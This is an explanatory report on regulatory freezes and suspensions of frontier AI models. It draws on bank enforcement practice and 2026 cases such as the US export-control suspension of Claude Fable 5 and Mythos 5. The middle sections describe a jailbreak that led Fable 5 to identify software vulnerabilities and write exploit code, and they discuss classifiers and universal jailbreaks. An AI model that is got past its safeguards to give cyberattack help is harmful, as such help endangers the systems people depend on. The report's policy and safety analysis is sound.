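# Business-line freezes as a remedy for frontier AI safety failures

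## What a business-line freeze is

A business-line freeze is an order that stops a company from launching new products, or from growing one line of its business, until a regulator accepts that the company has fixed a safety or compliance failure. The company usually keeps serving its existing customers. Bank regulators use freezes to limit growth. Similar remedies include the clinical hold, by which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) delays or suspends a drug trial, and the grounding of a type of aircraft such as the Boeing 737 MAX, which also takes away a product that customers are already using. In June 2026 the US government in effect froze two frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time), including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

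### How a frontier model is built and released

The developer is the company that trains a frontier model and decides on its release. The model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text and computer code. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a fairly simple method with surprisingly broad results, since a single model can then answer questions, translate and program. Further training shapes the model's behavior, for instance by making it more likely to refuse a dangerous request. The largest training runs took months and much of a company's computing power, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

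Developers and outside experts test the resulting model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and check whether people can reliably control it. The US government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Tests can miss things because some capabilities appear unexpectedly.

A safeguard is a measure that keeps a model from doing harm it could otherwise do. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who has access, and monitoring accounts. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. A developer makes most of its promises about safeguards in its safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities or risks require which safeguards. These frameworks now have some legal weight.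 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, counts them among the main elements of new laws in California, New York and Illinois, along with transparency and incident reporting.

A model can matter well before outsiders can buy it, because its developer may already be using it for the company's own work, which is called internal deployment. Anderljung and colleagues noted that internal deployment and small trials already blur the line between developing a model and deploying it. Release means making the model available to outsiders through a chatbot, an interface on which other companies build products, or a file that anyone may download. A developer can alter or switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a file that others have downloaded.

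A developer may also expand a model's capabilities after release by giving it new tools or more autonomy, training it further, or loosening its safeguards. An order that applied only to new models would not cover any of these changes.

### The cycle of a freeze

Halden, a hypothetical developer, sells access to a model called H-4 and will soon release a stronger one, H-5. In its safety framework, Halden promises that H-4 will not help anyone attack the software that runs a power grid. Government testers find a jailbreak that makes H-4 provide this help.

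The fullest written account of what could follow is *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), a manual for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. The manual covers corrective orders in general, which may include restrictions on a bank's activities.

The cycle begins when examiners identify a deficiency, which in the manual means a violation or an unsafe or unsound practice. They generally give the bank a chance to correct it before going further. If the bank fails to do so, or if the matter is serious enough, the OCC uses a formal order. A public order must state the facts and legal basis, list every restriction and set deadlines, and it should require no more than the deficiency warrants. If the bank's board agrees to sign, the order is a consent order, which means the bank accepts binding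 terms without a trial, usually without admitting fault. The OCC tries to present a proposed order to the bank within 180 days of starting the examination that led to it.

Then the firm writes a remediation plan. Halden's would have to explain how the jailbreak got past its safeguards, what the company will change, by when, and how to tell whether the change worked. The OCC generally decides within 30 days whether it objects to a plan, and examiners must first check progress within 90 days after that. To validate a fix, examiners must confirm that the bank made the promised change and that the change is effective. Halden would therefore need to show that its new filter is running and that skilled testers can no longer get past it.

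Deciding who should do the checking is harder for AI than for banks. OCC examiners must rely substantially on a bank's internal auditors if they have rated its audit function satisfactory. A regulator would have less reason to rely on Halden's own test team, because the standards for judging such teams are much newer than those for judging auditors.

The OCC ends an order when the bank reaches "substantial compliance", meaning it has met the essential requirements even if some minor ones remain unmet. Until then, if the bank stops meeting a requirement it had satisfied, examiners can mark that part of the order as breached again.

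The target times add up to 300 days from the start of an examination to the first check on a fix, not counting the weeks the firm spends writing its plan. The OCC may move faster when it sees the need. Still, 300 days is a long time in a field where a developer can release several models in a year.

### Other remedies for the same failure

Halden's failed test could lead a government to several quite different measures.

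| Remedy | H-4, already on sale | H-5, not yet released | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Stays available, but cannot expand | Halden must hold it back | The regulator accepts the fix |
| Fine | Stays available | Goes ahead | Payment |
| Recall | Halden withdraws it | Goes ahead | Repair or replacement of H-4 |
| Licence | Needed approval before its release | Needs approval too | Nothing; the rule is permanent |
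| Court injunction | Depends on what the judge forbids | Depends on what the judge forbids | A court decision |
| Moratorium | Usually stays available | No developer may release a comparable model | A set date or a political decision |

Bank supervisors use fines and freezes as successive steps rather than alternatives. In *Detecting, Preventing, and Addressing Too Big To Manage*, Michael Hsu (2023), then the acting head of the OCC, described four steps for large banks: a private finding, a public order that may come with a fine, a restriction on growth, and finally the forced sale of parts of the bank. He explained that the growth restriction is for banks that have missed agreed deadlines or broken similar rules again. Under this approach, Halden's first failure would probably lead to a private finding. A freeze after a single failed test would be stricter than ordinary bank practice, so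 its supporters have to argue that the possible harm from a frontier model justifies skipping steps.

A recall applies to a product customers already have. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a similar proposal, under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Shutting down H-4 would help if someone were using it to attack a power grid, but it would not by itself keep Halden from releasing H-5 a week later with the same hole in its safeguards.

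A judge decides whether to grant an injunction, so the outcome depends heavily on what the government has to prove. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that sets a high bar. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the bill would let a court block a model only over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Halden's jailbreak might not qualify, since testers found it before any attacker did. A freeze can apply earlier, when the failure is clear but harm is still only possible.

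A moratorium stops developers regardless of fault, including those whose safeguards worked, and Halden cannot end it by repairing H-4.

Under licensing, Halden would have had to show that H-4 was safe before selling it, whereas a freeze makes a developer prove its case only after something has gone wrong. Early proposals for regulating frontier AI included both ideas. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, from universities, think tanks and AI companies, suggested that a supervisory authority might name offenders publicly, fine them, and in extreme cases shut them out of the market. Their example of an extreme case was a company that kept releasing models useful to cybercriminals, causing billions of dollars in damage, while ignoring a regulator's repeated instructions. They also considered requiring licences to release frontier models and possibly to train them, but thought licensing right only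 for the riskiest activities and potentially too burdensome for the models of that year.

In 2024, Belfield argued for a form of licensing he called "release gate" regulation. Regulators would use independent tests to decide whether a high-risk model could be released, and could ask for more tests or stronger safeguards first. He also wanted governments to halt training runs that broke the rules, for example by starting without notice. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would combine a blocking power with a duty of care for AI companies.

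### When a freeze ends and what it covers

The term "freeze" covers two kinds of order with different exit conditions, the tests a firm must meet before the regulator lifts the restriction. One ends when the regulator approves the remediation plan, and the other lasts until the firm has carried out the plan.

The closest thing in American law to a plan-approval freeze is a U.S. Code rule for banks whose capital has fallen below the minimum. Such a bank must submit a plan for restoring its capital, generally within 45 days, and the regulator generally has another 60 days to act on it. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank may not let its average total assets rise from one quarter to the next. The regulator may accept only a plan that is based on realistic assumptions and is likely to succeed.

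Even after approval, any growth must fit the plan, and the bank's ratio of tangible equity to assets must be rising fast enough to reach an adequate level within a reasonable time. The bank generally also cannot enter a new line of business until it has begun carrying out the plan and the regulator has found that the new business would help the plan succeed.

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) against Wells Fargo is the model for a plan-completion freeze. It capped the bank's size until the bank had adopted and implemented its approved plans and an outside expert had reviewed the results. The bank did not meet these conditions until June 2025.

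The choice between requiring plan approval and requiring plan completion could make a difference of many months for Halden. If approval is enough, Halden can sell H-5 once it has a good plan on paper, even while the jailbreak still works on H-4, and the public bears the risk that the plan fails. Requiring completion shifts that risk to Halden, which can't sell H-5 until testers have tried and failed to break the repaired safeguards. The capital rule can let growth resume early because the regulator can check a number every quarter. No measure of jailbreak resistance is nearly as settled, which is a good reason to prefer completion for this kind of failure. Only a plan-completion order is a freeze in the strict sense, because approving a plan doesn't fix the failure.

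Orders also differ in how much of the company they cover. A freeze on one model might stop Halden from adding features or customers to H-4 but leave H-5 alone. That is proportionate if only H-4 has the fault, but nearly useless if H-5 has it too. The broadest orders cover everything new that a firm does. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed one for Meta in 2023, alleging that the company had violated a 2020 privacy order that carried a $5 billion penalty. The proposed order would have barred Meta from releasing any new or modified product, service or feature until an independent assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program complied fully and had no material gaps.

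Read literally, a ban that covers "modified" products would also delay repairs to existing ones, so an AI version would need an exception for safety fixes. The proposal remains untested. In April 2026, Meta was still asking a court to stop the commission from reopening the 2020 order, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

### The case for and against

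Supporters argue that fines are weak because a rich company can pay one, treat it as a cost of doing business and change very little. In *Reining in Repeat Offenders* (2022), a lecture published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, its then director Rohit Chopra recalled that Facebook's share price rose on news of its $5 billion settlement. He argued that at Wells Fargo the growth cap had got the bank's attention where a $100 million fine had not. That claim about attention rests on the impressions of officials who favoured the remedy, not on measurement. Hsu added a second reason, that a restriction on growth limits the risk while the repair is under way. This is the stronger argument for AI, because a freeze keeps a known weakness from spreading to a more capable model and to more users, whether or not Halden's managers experience it as a punishment.

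Critics call the remedy slow, blunt and open to misuse. The Federal Reserve (2026) described the Wells Fargo repairs as having "spanned nearly a decade". A freeze holds back harmless products along with harmful ones, and if H-5 had better safeguards than H-4, the freeze would keep users on the worse model. The most serious worry is that an official who alone decides when a company may grow again can use that power for purposes other than safety. American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay* reports that some legal scholars see too little accountability in caps with no end date. One of them, David Zaring, would prefer a sunset provision, so that a cap expires unless the regulator renews it. That would force the regulator to justify the cap at intervals, but a developer could wait for the cap to expire, and a regulator that lacked staff or resolve might let it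 lapse before the fault was fixed.

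## AI models that governments have already suspended

On June 9, 2026, the San Francisco company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on sale to the public with heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using either version, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

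### The order of June 12

Government officials called Anthropic at about 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and told it to withdraw the models because of a national security threat that they did not describe, according to a source cited in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a person close to the company who recalled that the callers wanted Fable 5 offline within 90 minutes.

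The legal order came later that afternoon, at 5:21 p.m. according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control law to forbid Anthropic to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

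American customers were formally allowed to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Its older models stayed on sale. The suspension was closer to grounding an aircraft than to capping a bank's growth, because it cut off existing users.

Lutnick's letter gave little justification for the restrictions. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reported in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) that Lutnick had given no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports could be accurate if Lutnick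 named a danger without giving evidence for it. Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specifics, and had to work out for itself that the government was worried about a jailbreak.

### The Amazon report

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, found the jailbreak. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, a task its safeguards should have blocked. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

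Amazon took the finding to Anthropic first, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then discussed the issue with US officials on the day of the order. People familiar with the conversation said he had raised broader concerns about frontier models rather than problems specific to Anthropic. Amazon declined to discuss it.

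Anthropic's main defence, set out in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was that this jailbreak gave attackers nothing new because they could get the same help from weaker models without any jailbreak. The company gave the same tasks to less capable models that were already available. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the single exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

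Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and stop the model from answering if a request looks dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, the company sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless as well, which is why Fable 5 could block even an ordinary request. Anthropic made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it believed the Amazon technique had unlocked only requests within that margin. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior, would be far worse, and Anthropic reported that no tester had found one for Fable 5.

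Administration officials described a much more serious problem. One told Axios that day that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos itself (*Scoop*, 2026). Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities. Anthropic disputes this, saying it found no Mythos-level capability in the Amazon report.

Anthropic's account is better supported than the officials', because Anthropic named the models it tested and the tasks it gave them, while the officials spoke anonymously and offered no test results. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and its comparison covers only the outputs in the Amazon report. Even if weaker models can find the same few bugs, the same technique might have got more out of Fable 5 on a harder target than any weaker model could produce.

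The jailbreak also doesn't explain the half of the order that covers Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to break and went only to recipients Anthropic approved. The natural worry with Mythos is that the wrong organisation gets access, and there is some sign that officials had this in mind. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the government was concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern fits the fear of diversion in Lutnick's letter much better than the Amazon finding does.

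### The government's account

Officials gave Anthropic's behavior as much weight as the flaw. One official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, which led to the letter. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had shown "recklessness" and had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. Several sources told the network that the government had made clear beforehand that this release would be the first test case for the president's new executive order on AI security, signed on June 2. By this account, Anthropic could have avoided export controls if it had engaged more deeply that Friday.

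Anthropic's side disputes nearly all of the officials' account. One official claimed the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic replied that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything, since nobody had told it what to fix. No public record establishes what people said on the calls.

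The fullest account on the record came a month later from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. Testifying before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done that analysis, Kessler said the job belonged to CAISI, elsewhere in the department. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that a letter of this kind did not require their review.

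CAISI already had an agreement with Anthropic to test models before release, and people close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch only days earlier. Anthropic said it had spent weeks working with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others on attempts to break the safeguards. Kessler did not say whether the department's testers had changed their minds within days or the department had acted on something they had not examined.

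### How the controls came off

Lutnick did not publish an exit condition, and officials gave reporters different ones. One official told Axios on June 12 that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Another told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could resolve the dispute. The difference matters to a developer because it can patch a jailbreak but can do little to speed up the government's work on its own systems.

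Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met officials almost every day. Lutnick held regular calls with the company, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, joined at least one of the working meetings.

Mythos came back first. On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" to let certain trusted partners use it. More than 100 US companies and government agencies could use the model without a licence, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

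To fix Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that recognises the behavior described in the Amazon report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier stops a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic promised to refine it over the following weeks.

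The 99% figure covers only the one technique in the Amazon report, and it comes from the company that made the repair. CAISI's researchers ran their own tests of both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", although that verdict reached the public through Anthropic's announcement. The verdict is also an odd basis for lifting an order, because if the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, it does little to show that the repair made Fable 5 safe to release. A bank examiner working from the OCC's manual would have wanted evidence about the repair itself.

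Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. He wrote on X that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models and withdrawn the June 12 controls, and in a second post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* carried both posts and added that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

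His letter to the company gives a better idea. In it Lutnick listed three commitments:

- to look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for a request;
- to work with the government on protocols for releasing these and future models;
- to report malicious activity.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane quotes the letter's final paragraph in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (Spencer Fane, 2026) and points out that he set no criteria for doing so and that the detailed terms remain undisclosed.

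Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. Before it releases a model that advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, it will give government testers access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to assist them. It will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and hand over the new safeguards for independent testing. It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It will also help write a voluntary security standard for the industry, alongside a jailbreak severity scale it has begun drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

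The three commitments in Lutnick's letter have little to do with the flaw that prompted the order. They cover Anthropic's future conduct, including with models it has not yet built, and the classifier is not among them. The government therefore gained a continuing say over later releases as well as a repair. Officials might reasonably answer that they intended this, since they described Anthropic's attitude as the problem. By September, Lutnick sounded content. He told Axios (*Lutnick*, 2026) "They've done what we asked" and said his department trusted the company.

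### GPT-5.6 and the limited preview

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, then asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

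OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, opening it to around 20 companies on June 26, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos. To add a customer, OpenAI shared the name with the government and waited for feedback, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) describe in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The company had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would vet each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

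A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure that the safeguards were adequate. Nobody accused OpenAI of a safety failure. OpenAI's own tests suggested that the model was strong but below the company's highest danger level. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the most powerful of the three versions, had found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not turned them into a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single high-end AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and human testers kept looking during the preview.

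Besides satisfying the government, the preview was useful to OpenAI, which wanted to learn whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate users. That is hard to find out before a model has users. But OpenAI objected to the arrangement in the same announcement, writing that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

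CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9. A White House official disputed that account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of a release was entirely up to the company.

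That is hard to reconcile with other events at the time. Lutnick had called Altman two days before the preview began, and sources cited by Tom's Hardware said he warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without approval from government agencies. OpenAI could also see what had happened to Anthropic, whose best model was offline that same week. Kessler himself made the connection at the July hearing, saying that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route. The request to OpenAI had no legal force, but refusing it would have carried considerable risk.

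Altman told CNBC on launch day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he gave no details (Smillie 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Without them, outsiders cannot judge whether the 13-day wait made the model safer. The government was checking a new model rather than responding to a failure, so the episode looks more like Belfield's "release gate" than a freeze.

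### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy had suspended a leading AI product three years earlier, in a far more orderly way. On March 20, 2023, a data breach exposed some ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. On March 30, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. It announced the order the next day, and ChatGPT went offline in the country.

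The breach had drawn the Garante's attention, but the regulator's legal grounds were wider. Its notice, reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), listed four problems. OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, and it appeared to have no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and nothing kept children away from unsuitable answers.

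On April 11 the Garante adopted a list of what OpenAI had to do to get the order lifted. Garante's *ChatGPT*, published the next day, gives the details. By April 30 the company had to post a clear notice about its use of data and show it to Italians before they signed up. It had to ask users to confirm their age. It could no longer use its contract with users to justify training on personal data, and had to rely on their consent or on "legitimate interest", a ground that European privacy law allows. It also had to let people object to the use of their data and correct false statements about themselves, or have the statements erased if correction was technically impossible.

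For its other tasks, OpenAI had until May 15 to run an information campaign in the Italian media, until May 31 to submit a plan for a proper age-verification system, and until September 30 to put that system into operation. The Garante thus required some repairs before ChatGPT could return and allowed others to follow. This approach falls between a plan-approval freeze and a plan-completion freeze. One risk is that a company has less reason to hurry with the remaining repairs once its product is back.

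OpenAI wrote to the Garante describing the changes it had made, and ChatGPT returned on April 28, two days ahead of the deadline. The regulator explained why in a public statement, reported in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). Its investigation continued, and in November 2024 it issued a further order against OpenAI, partly for failing to notify it of the original breach. The Court of Rome annulled that order in March 2026. According to Advant Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

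The Italian conditions were easier to write than conditions for Fable 5 would have been. Anyone can open a website and check whether it has a privacy notice and an age gate. Resistance to jailbreaks is a matter of degree, and Anthropic itself believes perfect resistance is probably impossible.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

The most recent cases before Fable 5 concerned harm that had already happened. In January 2026 Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked access to Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, after users had used it to make sexual images from photographs of real people without those people's consent. Malaysia restored access later that month, after X had added safeguards. Indonesia restored access at the start of February, based on written commitments from X, and warned that it could block Grok again.

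A national block of this kind is less targeted than the Italian order, since it cuts off every use of the chatbot to stop one. It also applies only within that country, so the developer can keep offering the service elsewhere.

| Case | Authority | Trigger | Scope | Duration | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department, under export-control law | Jailbreak report from Amazon; officials also cited Anthropic's response | Foreign nationals on paper, all users in practice | 18 days | None published; lifted after a new classifier and commitments on future conduct |
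| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | Same | Fear of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Same | 14 days for approved US organisations; 18 days until the controls ended | None published; some US organisations approved first |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | White House request without a formal order | High cyber capability; no failure alleged | Public release; about 20 approved companies had access at first | 13 days | More government testing; OpenAI's changes undisclosed |
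| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Italian data-protection authority | Data breach, then wider privacy failings | Processing of Italian users' data | About four weeks | Published list, with some items due after the service returned |
| Grok, 2026 | Indonesian and Malaysian governments | Sexual images of real people made without consent | All access within each country | About two weeks in Malaysia, three in Indonesia | New safeguards in Malaysia; written commitments in Indonesia |

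## Legal powers to freeze a frontier model

The governments in these cases used laws written for other purposes. Italy relied on privacy law and the United States on export controls. On August 2, 2026, the European Union gained enforcement powers designed for dangerous AI models. Members of the US Congress have proposed several laws that would grant similar powers, but none had been enacted by early December. These powers differ in what the government may stop, what it must find first, who decides, how long an order lasts, and whether the developer must fix anything to get it lifted.

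### The EU AI Act

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to seriously harm health, safety or society across the Union. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that frontier models reached around 2023.

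If the AI Office hears about the jailbreak in Halden's H-4, it can start by demanding documents under Article 91. It can then evaluate the model under Article 92 if the documents are not enough to determine whether Halden has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. A systemic-risk investigation is expected mainly after a formal alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests, and it can require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. Before demanding access, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with Halden about its internal tests and safeguards.

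Article 93 covers what happens next. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer:

- take steps to comply with the Act's general duties, such as those on documentation;
- put mitigation measures in place, if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk;
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

In EU product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also covers products customers already have. If a developer ignores a Commission request to do either, Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

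Article 93 requires a serious and substantiated concern only for mitigation measures. Read literally, it could let the Commission take H-4 off the market without such a concern, as long as withdrawal was necessary and appropriate. A court would probably not accept that the harsher measure needs less proof, since EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. Still, the wording leaves room for the Commission to restrict a model because its developer ignored earlier requests, which is how bank regulators use growth limits.

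Halden could also settle by committing, during the dialogue, to address the systemic risk. The Commission may then make the commitment binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This works much like a consent order and is the nearest thing in the Act to a remediation plan. But the Commission can close the matter when it accepts the commitment, before Halden has fulfilled it, so the arrangement resembles a plan-approval freeze. Article 101 does not expressly list breaking a commitment among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission might have to request the same measure formally and fine Halden only if it refused again.

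Article 93 sets no maximum length for a restriction and no test for lifting one. The Commission could write a test into its decision, but it does not have to. For example, the decision could allow H-4 to return once outside experts have tried and failed to break the repaired safeguards.

The power to restrict, withdraw or recall also concerns supply to the market. It does not clearly cover a model that Halden uses only for its own work, and an order about H-4 would not automatically apply to H-5. The powers are only four months old, so practice on these points is not yet settled.

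### Export controls and the June executive order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad, though American export law was not designed to regulate AI safeguards. Giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, which is why the June order could apply to Anthropic's foreign employees. The department's regulations also let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a general rule.

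The usual ground for such a letter is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a prohibited use or user, such as a foreign military intelligence service. The decision therefore depends on who might get the model, not on the quality of the developer's safeguards. Halden could have terrible safeguards and still be free to sell H-4 to Americans. In practice, as Anthropic found, a developer that cannot check its users' nationality has to block everyone.

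The law sets no time limit on the requirement and mandates no remediation plan. The department lifts it when it no longer thinks it is needed. Lutnick could therefore settle for commitments about Anthropic's future conduct, which a statute with fixed conditions for lifting the requirement might not have allowed. The office of Rep. Lieu, whose own bill is discussed below, said the department had to "awkwardly use an export law" because it had nothing better.

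Ten days before the June order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which took the opposite approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes its purpose as protecting federal systems against AI-enabled threats and working with companies on AI security. According to The Washington Times (2026), the order lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to "covered frontier models", those above a certain level of cyber capability. It expressly states that this does not create a licensing or clearance requirement. An official who wanted to block a release therefore needed some other legal authority.

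It has since become harder to tell voluntary measures from compulsory ones. In October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the administration's approach a "de facto" licensing system and pointed out that the administration had not published the framework behind it. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. In December a White House task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An auditor may well find the next Fable-style flaw, but the government would still have to rely on export law or informal pressure to stop the model.

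### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have gone furthest among the states in regulating frontier AI, and their laws are based on disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach, in which developers write safety frameworks, publish them and follow them.

California's SB 53 requires Halden to publish its safety framework and follow it. The jailbreak could put Halden in breach of its promise about power grids, and the state attorney general could sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for a company that spends billions on training, and neither law sets up a regulator with the power to take H-4 off the market or hold H-5 back.

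Halden might not even have to report the jailbreak as an incident, because government testers found the flaw before anyone used it. The states' definition of a "critical safety incident" generally requires actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft from June.

The state laws help with a freeze indirectly. SB 53 puts developers' commitments in writing, and without a written record a regulator cannot easily show that a developer broke them. Much depends on how the states carry out their laws, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state. California may go further. On December 7 a state senator introduced bills that would create safety standards, ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, and temporarily ban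 self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). The temporary ban would be a moratorium rather than a freeze.

### The FRONTIER Act

Any federal proposal discussed here that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

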